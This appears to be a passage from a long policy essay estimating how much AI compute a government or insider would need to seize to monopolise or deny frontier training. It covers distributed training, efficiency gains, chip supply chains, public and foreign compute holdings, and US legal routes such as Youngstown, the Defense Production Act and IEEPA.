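100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

Epoch AI allowed the sites another quarter of a second per update to exchange data, so that the network would add at most five days to the run. Light takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because each link would need to carry 6 million gigabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

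Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can find enough power for one. A distributed run needs more complicated software and can fail in more places, and the owner has to get permits in several states. Epoch AI's calculation also assumes dedicated fiber and sites that one organization designed to work together. Someone who captured 23 unrelated data centers would have neither, and would probably have to build a network between them before using them for one large run.

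Microsoft has already built such links. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a private network that connects its two Fairwater data centers and will eventually reach others. The company had installed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, increasing its total mileage by more than 25 percent in a year. According to *Infinite scale* (2025), the network also lets Microsoft assign different kinds of AI work to different sites. Microsoft says the sites can train one model together, but it has not published measurements of how much speed this loses.

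The two Fairwater sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, of which 769,000 are in Atlanta. Someone who took over Microsoft would get both sites and the network between them, but the Atlanta buildings alone would be enough for Grok 4's training run.

Other methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which sites don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to changes from sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site can catch up later.

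The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found similar performance on standard tests. They also simulated frequent hardware failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. The cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful training when the chips were split into eight separate groups, compared with 58 percent under an ordinary method that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so the result for more than a million is a prediction.

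In one experiment, the researchers combined two generations of Google's TPUs, and the slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest even before they added delays. The model still performed about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others. A seizer could use the method to combine captured chips of different ages. If the seizure was meant to deny computing to others, the remaining owners could use it to pool their chips.

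*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, also reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. However, frontier models are far larger and have more data to exchange.

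Some groups have gone further and trained models over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest such run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained separately for 30 steps at a time and then shared only the most important changes, in a compressed form more than 146 times smaller than the full set.

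The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run's compute can be estimated as:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found the same gap for the largest earlier runs of this kind. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the groups behind these runs are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

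Distributed training also becomes less efficient as more groups of chips take part. In DiLoCo, going from one group to eight affects performance about as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one centralized system. Even with that penalty, the 5.8 million H100e outside the hyperscalers would be equivalent to about 970,000 in a centralized system, or six Grok 4 runs.

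Denial is therefore harder in principle, because small sites can contribute to a large run, but nobody outside a few large companies has publicly shown this at frontier scale. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* points out that a technology giant that spreads its chips across several data centers still owns them, so a seizer who works through companies faces the same number of targets.

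### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Epoch AI describes a "compute efficiency gain" as the factor by which an innovation reduces the training compute needed for a given level of capability. With a gain of two, developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute, or use the same compute as if they had twice as much.

Several estimates of the total gain are close to one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that questions how well people understand these figures, quotes Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. It also quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). That last estimate is for inference, and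 is based on the fall in the price of using models with published weights, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year by comparing how performance relates to compute in two families of models.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its median result is a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average that relies on the author's judgment gives 60-fold. Some of these models may have been trained on the outputs of larger ones, which would make progress look faster than it would be for a developer working alone.

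These rates can be applied to the 161,000 H100s that a model like Grok 4 would take over 90 days.

| Annual gain | H100s after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 57,000 | 20,000 |
| 3.5-fold | 46,000 | 13,000 |
| 16-fold | 10,000 | 600 |
| 60-fold | 2,700 | 45 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer with about 20,000 H100s could match Grok 4 after two years. The 5.8 million H100e left after a seizure of the hyperscalers would be enough for hundreds of clusters of that size. To keep a fixed level of capability from everyone else, someone would have to capture smaller owners each year.

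Small owners may benefit less than these averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses 2025 research that concluded that most of the measured progress in basic language model training came from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute. If that is right, a method that saves a large laboratory a lot of compute might save a small one very little, and the table would overstate how quickly small clusters could catch up.

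A seizer pursuing denial could also settle for keeping its rivals behind. After taking the hyperscalers, it would have 14.2 million H100e, about 2.4 times the others' 5.8 million. If efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, the others could match the seizer's starting capability with their own chips in less than nine months. If they could pool only a tenth of their chips, it would take about two and a half years. The seizer's own methods would improve too, and having more chips for experiments might help it stay ahead.

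### New chips

A seizure captures chips that already exist, and companies are adding new ones very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year and the seizer got none of the new chips, a 71 percent share would fall to about 24 percent after one year and 8 percent after two:

share after *t* years = 71% ÷ 3^*t*

The seizer would lose its majority in less than four months. In about six months, new deliveries to everyone else would equal the amount it had captured.

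The world had 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and has about 38 million now, eleven months later. That is 2.4 to 3.2 times as many, a range consistent with rapid growth but too wide to confirm a tripling. Growth could slow after a seizure, since the five hyperscalers were the largest buyers and the remaining companies might not have the money, buildings or electricity to take their place. Even if chipmakers delivered only as much in the following year as in 2025, about 13 million H100e, the seizer's share would fall to about 43 percent.

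The seizer would also probably get some of the new chips. A seizer who controlled the hyperscalers through their boards could keep buying chips under their existing contracts. To keep a 71 percent share, the seizer would need 71 percent of all new chips, or about 28 million H100e in the first year if the stock tripled. Denial would therefore require lasting influence over the companies that make AI chips or decide who can buy them.

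Each stage of chip production depends on only a few companies. Epoch AI's data on chip owners covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Designers usually outsource manufacturing, most of them to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor that supply it with data quickly. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

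| Stage | Main companies | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia supplied more than half of the AI compute sold through 2025, and Google about a fifth |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | About 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and nearly all leading AI chips outside China |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory, with SK Hynix above half in 2025 |
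| Lithography | ASML | The only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines |

The table lists ten companies. A seizer who already held the hyperscalers would have Google and Amazon, which leaves eight. Stopping most new supply wouldn't require all eight, because a chip has to pass through every stage. Seizing TSMC alone would cover most new AI chips outside China, whoever designed them. Seizing Nvidia would cover more than half, but Google, AMD and Amazon could still order more from TSMC. A seizer would probably need all three memory companies, since the others could expand production if one stopped selling.

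The stages also differ in how quickly a stoppage would matter. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, deliveries would fall within months, once its customers had used up the chips already in production. Control of ASML would have a much slower effect, because chipmakers could keep using their existing machines for years. They would first lose the ability to build new factories, and some would later have trouble getting spare parts and repairs. None of this would affect chips already delivered, including the 4 to 8 million H100e awaiting installation at the end of 2025.

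A seizer who controlled TSMC would still have to deal with China separately, because Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older ones, and its chips are slower and harder to make in large numbers. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips and would try to take over TSMC's customers, although moving a design to another factory usually takes a year or more.

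The few suppliers are spread across several countries. TSMC is Taiwanese, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, ASML is Dutch, and Nvidia, AMD and Micron are American. An American seizer that fully controlled the hyperscalers would still need foreign companies, or the governments with authority over them, to cooperate for as long as it meant to deny others computing.

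## How much compute is in public, academic and foreign hands?

Seizing the compute of the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025 would have left about 5.8 million H100e with other owners. Governments and universities held very little of this. Five of the main public machines in the United States and Europe together have about 92,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of the 5.8 million. Companies own nearly all the rest, including just over 1 million H100e in China.

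An American seizer could sometimes reach chips outside the United States, because American companies own many of them. But the governments of the countries where those chips are located could take them first.

### The shift to private ownership

Governments owned the largest AI machines until a few years ago. In June 2019 the largest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with about 28,000 Nvidia chips. In June 2023 it was Frontier, at the same laboratory. A Meta system had passed Frontier by June 2024, and by March 2025 xAI's Colossus 1 had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

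*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It includes a system if its chips suited large-scale AI training, it stood on a single campus, and it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. Companies' share of the systems' total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The public share, which includes universities, fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The rest belonged to joint public and private projects.

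Much of the change comes from differences in spending. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, cost about $600 million, while the hardware for Colossus 1 cost an estimated $7 billion. Governments also tend to build a few machines for research, while large technology companies build dozens to serve customers.

The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They include about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably well below 15 percent.

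The public share of the world's compute could be far below the 15 percent in the data. As a rough calculation, the American, Chinese and European Union systems in the data had about 1 million H100e in March 2025, and 15 percent of that would be about 150,000. If the data cover 10 to 20 percent of the world total, that total was between 5 and 10 million H100e. Public machines would then have had 1.5 to 3 percent of the world's compute if the data included all of them, or 3 to 6 percent if the data included half.

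Epoch AI now maintains the data under the name GPU clusters. It estimates that the total performance of public clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year and that of private clusters 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of public to private capacity halves about every 20 months. Public researchers can still rent chips from cloud companies, but anyone who seized control of those companies could cut off that access.

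In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the data and China had about 15 percent. Epoch AI gave the same shares for May and described Germany, Japan and France, which once had leading supercomputers, as marginal. China's share had been about 20 percent at the start of 2019 and 40 percent at the start of 2022. Pilz and his colleagues weren't sure whether that rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

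The size of the American lead over China also depends on the unit. The country shares use 16-bit speeds, which put the United States about five times ahead. The American systems had 850,000 H100e, the Chinese 110,000 and the European Union's 50,000, which put the United States nearly eight times ahead of China. Many of the Chinese systems apparently use chips that gain little speed from working in 8-bit numbers.

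### The main public and academic machines

None of the main public machines now operating comes close to 161,000 H100e, the amount needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. The table shows how long each would take if it did nothing else, calculated as:

days = 90 × 161,000 ÷ H100e

| Machine | Owner or host | Thousand H100e | Time for Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | US Department of Energy | 44 | 11 months |
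| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre | 24 | 20 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss federal universities and institutes | 11 | 3.6 years |
| Frontier, Tennessee | US Department of Energy | 7 | 5.4 years |
| Isambard-AI, England | University of Bristol | 5.4 | 7.3 years |

The figures for El Capitan, JUPITER and Alps come from Epoch AI. Frontier's figure is based on its 16-bit speed, since its AMD chips are no faster at 8-bit work. Isambard-AI, which the British government paid for, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100.

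Even if all five machines could work together, they would take about five months to do Grok 4's training run. They are in four countries and are already used for other work. El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, so its owner would have to interrupt a defense program to train a language model on it.

Private contractors help run the American machines. The Department of Energy owns El Capitan, but a company whose partners include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel manages Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the machine is housed. A partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle manages Oak Ridge. A president could direct the department without taking over a technology company, though the operating staff would still work for the contractors.

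The department's next machines could be much larger. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and a smaller one called Equinox with 10,000. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e and could complete Grok 4's run in 58 days. Equinox would have 25,000 and take 19 months. The department also plans two systems, Lux and Discovery, with AMD chips at Oak Ridge.

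Solstice would be the first machine in this group large enough to do the run in 90 days, but it would still depend partly on the hyperscalers. The department is working with Oracle and Nvidia, and the plan relies partly on private investment. Someone who took over Oracle might gain influence over what is nominally a government machine.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on existing government and university systems, along with cloud credits and other services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It has no large machine of its own, so adding its capacity to the total would count many of the same chips twice.

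University clusters are far smaller. Princeton University bought 300 H100s for its researchers, which would take more than 130 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Horizon, a new national machine for academic research at the University of Texas at Austin, was planned with about 4,000 Blackwell chips, or 10,000 H100e, and would need about four years. It was also planned for a commercial data center owned by Sabey, so the university would depend on a private landlord.

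India's public pool has more chips than most national machines, but private cloud companies own the chips. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission offered startups and researchers more than 38,000 chips of many different types at subsidized prices. If the average chip were as fast as an H100 and all of them could work together, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in just over a year. But the chips are spread among several suppliers, and the government controls the subsidy more directly than the hardware.

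### Europe's existing capacity and plans

The European Union wants to build five "gigafactories", large AI data centers with at least 100,000 H100e each. One of that size could complete Grok 4's training run in less than five months, and all five together could do it in about a month. Epoch AI lists them as joint public and private projects with a target date of late 2026. When it recorded that date, the EU was still asking for proposals and had not chosen sites, so the target was already optimistic.

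Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's AI future, puts Europe's current share of world AI compute at roughly 5 percent. That share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 1 million, about 40 times JUPITER's capacity. Most of Europe's compute is now in the Nordic countries. The forecast projects that European capacity will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with 37 percent of the 2031 total in France.

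Europe's share would rise to 8 percent in 2028, then fall back to just above 5 percent by 2031 because other regions are building too. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced. Many of these depend on financing and power connections, and the earlier delays at American sites suggest that some will open late.

The forecast also measures regional shares in two different ways. It takes China's share from Epoch AI's data on chip owners but bases Europe's on a list of data centers in Europe. An American company's data center in Norway therefore counts as European. A European government could occupy that data center, but Europe's share doesn't show how much compute European companies own.

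### China

Smuggled chips could raise Chinese companies' total at the end of 2025 from just over 1 million H100e to between 1.3 and 2.6 million, or roughly 7 to 13 percent of the world's compute. That total would be enough for 8 to 16 simultaneous Grok 4 runs if the owners could pool their chips.

Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 5 percent when measured in H100e but 11.5 percent when measured in gigawatts of power, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Anyone planning a seizure who counted megawatts would overestimate how much computing China could still do.

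The main Chinese owners include ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, as well as the state-owned telephone companies. Epoch AI's ownership estimates treat Chinese companies as one group, so they can't be used to work out a minimum number of owners within China. Its data on GPU clusters aren't much more help, because they include only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Epoch AI also hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to protect its public sources, according to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025).

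Local and national governments have their own computing centers. China had 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). A national program to build data centers in the country's west aimed for a total capacity of 300 × 10^18 32-bit operations per second by 2025. That equals about 600,000 H100s at the speed of the chip's specialized AI circuits, or 4.5 million at the speed of its ordinary ones. The target also covers more than AI, so it is a poor guide to how much frontier compute the state controls.

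Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the best-documented Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e, 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. In a report published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier found that the site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The ratio is closer to 5.5 percent with the later, higher estimate for Colossus 2.

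Three buildings supply this capacity. The first started operating around June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. The second was operating by May 2026 and the third by August. Epoch AI inferred these dates partly from colored smears on the cooling fans in satellite images. A satellite photographs each color at a slightly different moment, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear. Epoch AI also used parked cars and water vapor above the cooling towers as evidence.

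| Date | Buildings operating | Thousand H100e | Time for Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19 | 25 months |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41 | 12 months |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81 | 6 months |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 104 | 4.6 months |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 141 | 3.4 months |

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power for the same peak speed. Horinger's estimated cost per H100e is about $79,000, compared with about $47,000 for Colossus 1. The Horinger campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, according to one unconfirmed report.

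DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans another large Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, not training. Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger's fifth building implies that each chip equals about half an H100, so the order would add about 78,000 H100e. The site, at Ulanqab, could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

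China's supply of memory chips limits how fast Huawei can expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia roughly 100 times Huawei's computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

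Chinese developers will probably keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the difficulty with domestic chips to unstable and poorly documented software. Developers could still train on those chips at a higher cost if they had no alternative.

### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

In the Gulf, local companies provide much of the land, power and financing, while American companies supply the chips and often rent the finished capacity. The table lists projects from Epoch AI's clusters data and their planned sizes.

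| Project | Country | Thousand H100e | Main companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | United Arab Emirates | 250 | G42, OpenAI |
| Three G42 data centers for Microsoft | United Arab Emirates | 85 | G42, Microsoft |
| Humain, first phase | Saudi Arabia | 45 | Humain |
| YTL AI | Malaysia | 39 | YTL Power |

G42 is an Emirati technology company, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. At its planned size, the first phase of Stargate UAE could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. Epoch AI inferred the phase's chip count from its planned 200 megawatts of power, so the true capacity may be quite different.

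Later plans are far larger. Stargate UAE is supposed to be part of a five-gigawatt campus, which G42 would build and several American companies would help operate. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus would have 20 million H100e in 2030. That would equal all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but the campus may never reach that size.

Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil also have gigawatt-scale projects. Together with the Emirati campus, these projects total almost 24 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031. It forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 percent of world AI compute by the end of the decade.

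The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, has become a major location for data centers in Southeast Asia. The DayOne site at Nusajaya was due to reach 490,000 H100e in October 2026, enough to complete Grok 4's training run in about a month. DayOne is a Singapore company that separated from GDS, a Chinese data center operator, and Chinese companies reportedly rent a lot of capacity in Johor. American cloud companies have also built or leased data centers in Malaysia.

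Foreign sites matter to the minimum number of targets because a host government could capture one, such as Nusajaya, without taking over any American company. It would still need engineers, software and access credentials. If it seized American-owned chips, it could also expect the United States to block further chip exports.

### Who can reach a site abroad?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, 2025) separates three questions: where the data center is, which country's company provides the computing, and which country's company supplied the chips. A country can have an AI data center at home and still depend on foreign companies for both the computing and the chips.

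| Site | Location | Computing provider | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | American | American |
| Horinger | China | Chinese | Chinese |
| JUPITER | Germany | European | American |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | Emirati and American | American |
| YTL AI | Malaysia | Malaysian | American |

A data center's location determines whose police and courts can reach it. Short of war or an agreement with the host country, a government can occupy data centers only on its own territory. The host country can also cut off a site's electricity or stop staff from entering.

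A government can also reach data centers in other countries through providers based in its own. An American parent company can have staff in the United States change or stop the work on machines in Europe or Asia, so whoever controls the parent may not need anyone at the foreign site. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, already lets US authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. The law doesn't cover the use of chips, but it too relies on the government's jurisdiction over the company.

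Foreign law can affect a provider's services in a third country too. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Chip suppliers have less immediate power. If Nvidia stopped cooperating, its chips at JUPITER would normally keep working, although spare parts and software updates would become harder to get. A supplier's government can do more to prevent expansion, because it can refuse export licenses. This matters most in the Gulf, where the largest projects still need many more American chips.

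A host state can respond to foreign orders by taking control of a local subsidiary away from its foreign owner. In 1965 the US government told Fruehauf, an American trailer manufacturer, to stop its French subsidiary from completing an order destined for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and a Paris court appointed a temporary administrator, who let the subsidiary fulfill the contract.

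In a more recent case, the Dutch government used an emergency law in September 2025 to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which disrupted car production in several countries. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had authority over the company's headquarters, but much of the production depended on that factory.

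The same could happen if an American seizer took over a hyperscaler. The parent company might shut down its foreign sites before the host governments could act, or the hosts might seize the sites before the parent could remove its software and data. If the staff at those sites sided with their own government, it would have a much better chance of getting the chips to work.

Epoch AI says US hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, but its ownership estimates don't show how their chips are divided by country. The effect of foreign seizures on denial can still be expressed as a formula. If a fraction *f* of the five hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e were abroad and host governments took all of it, the compute outside the seizer's control would be:

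5.8 million + *f* × 14.2 million

Every 10 percent of the hyperscalers' chips that host governments took would add 1.4 million H100e to the remainder, enough for almost nine simultaneous Grok 4 runs if the chips could be pooled. If a fifth of the chips were abroad and host governments took them all, the remainder would grow from 5.8 million to 8.6 million H100e. Chips that the parent company had disabled would add less, at least until the host's engineers got them running again.

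## By what routes could a government or an insider take control?

An American president has no general power to take over a private company's data centers. Narrower laws let the government demand goods and services, block some transactions and, in a few circumstances, take possession of a plant. The government can also buy shares or pressure a company through contracts and licenses. A chief executive may not need any of these powers, because the staff who run the company's chips already take orders from management.

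Courts can block most of these routes, but they need time, and a large data center can do a lot of training in a few weeks.

### Physical occupation

Anyone occupying data centers would have to take them one at a time. One large site would be enough for a frontier training run, but half of the tracked compute is spread over about 15 sites. Occupiers without the credentials and engineers needed to run a site could shut it down more easily than they could use it.

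A private group that tried to seize data centers would be committing serious crimes. Government forces would need legal authority. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable seizures of property, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has authorized it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against a rebellion or when obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law. The Insurrection Act does not give soldiers the power to run a company's business. A governor can call out the state's National Guard, but only for sites in that state.

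The US government has used soldiers to take control of a company before. In April 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt had the government take over the Chicago operations of the retailer Montgomery Ward because it had defied a wartime labor order. When the chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. The government returned the business in May, then seized it again in December along with other company properties.

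### Emergency orders and the steel seizure

The leading case on emergency seizures is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union planned a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of steel, and on April 8 he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, which belonged to more than 80 companies.

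Sawyer sent the companies written orders that made their own presidents operating managers for the United States, so he didn't need to occupy the mills. The presidents obeyed under protest, the workers stayed on the job and the mills kept producing steel. Several companies sued immediately. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three, on June 2.

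Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. Truman's lawyers argued that he had the power as commander in chief, but Black answered that this role didn't let Truman take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

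Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now cite more often than Black's. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

| What Congress has done | The president's power | How it might apply to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | A priority order that meets the conditions of a statute |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | A short emergency measure that no statute addresses |
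| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | At its "lowest ebb" | A seizure that ignores the conditions Congress has set |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A president who seized data centers would argue for the middle one, since Congress has never voted on such a seizure. The owners would reply that Congress has passed several laws setting conditions for when the government may take a plant, and that a president can't ignore them. The owners' argument seems stronger, but a court might hesitate to accept it during a war.

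The steel companies won in 55 days, which was fast for a case of its size. At the rate calculated earlier, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. A government that held the site for 55 days could finish five such runs if the engineers kept working. It could also copy the finished weights, and a court might struggle to ensure that every copy was destroyed.

### Laws that allow possession or control

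Two old statutes come closer to authorizing a seizure. The Military Selective Service Act, best known for the draft, lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses to fill such an order, the president can seize and run the plant, and the government has to pay. The law covers "articles or materials", so it may not extend to computing time.

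The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take over or close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether the act covers data centers, which send and receive data by cable but mainly process it.

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 far more often, mainly for sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The president can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. This freezes the property, but the owner keeps the title. The president can confiscate property outright only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked, and then only from foreigners involved in the hostilities.

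IEEPA is therefore more useful for keeping foreigners away from American compute than for taking it from American owners. In January 2021 President Donald Trump used the act to order rules that would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Courts have allowed large actions under the act, including the transfer of frozen Iranian assets in 1981. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act didn't let Trump impose tariffs, which suggests that the justices wouldn't easily read it as allowing the president to seize companies.

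### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Compensation doesn't make a seizure lawful if the president had no authority to order it. If the seizure is lawful, owners usually can't stop it by objecting to the price, and they may have to sue for the money afterward.

The government must also compensate owners for temporary seizures. In 1943 it took over the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and ran the Pewee Coal Company's mine for over five months. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that this was a taking, even though the company's managers had stayed in place, and that the government owed Pewee for losses from a wage increase the government had ordered.

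For a data center, a court would probably start from the market rent, such as the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX. For a permanent taking, Colossus 1's construction cost of about $47,000 per H100e gives a rough figure for the hyperscalers' chips and buildings:

14.2 million × $47,000 ≈ $670 billion

The compensation award could be lower, because newer chips cost less for the same computing and older ones have lost value. Even so, a president would have trouble paying for a lawful seizure on this scale without Congress.

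### Compulsory contracts and priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defense and to fill it before other customers' orders. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies. Government agencies use these powers routinely, and the Pentagon alone places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, most of them for ordinary military supplies.

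A priority order for computing could be large enough for frontier work without disrupting the supplier much. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would take less than 5 percent of the compute Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. The government would have to give the order to only one company, whose engineers would keep running the machines. If Microsoft delayed OpenAI's work to fill the order, the Defense Production Act would protect Microsoft from paying OpenAI damages. A person who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

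Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by telling companies to set aside part of their capacity. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its needs any other way without serious disruption. Allocation is the part of the DPA most relevant to denial, but the government has rarely used it since the Cold War. A president who wanted to shut down rival laboratories would have to show how that served national defense.

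Other parts of the act let the government make loans, buy equipment for private factories and collect information. President Joe Biden used the last of these powers in 2023 when he ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let the government take ownership of a company or dismiss its managers, and Title I doesn't let it force individuals to work. The original 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them, as it has many times.

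It is less clear whether the government could use the DPA to change a company's terms of sale. The regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or orders something it doesn't supply. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, or that a model without its safeguards is a different product. The government could reply that the restrictions exist only in the contract and that it wants the same model everyone else gets. The Pentagon nearly tested this in February 2026, when it threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

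### Purchase or an equity stake

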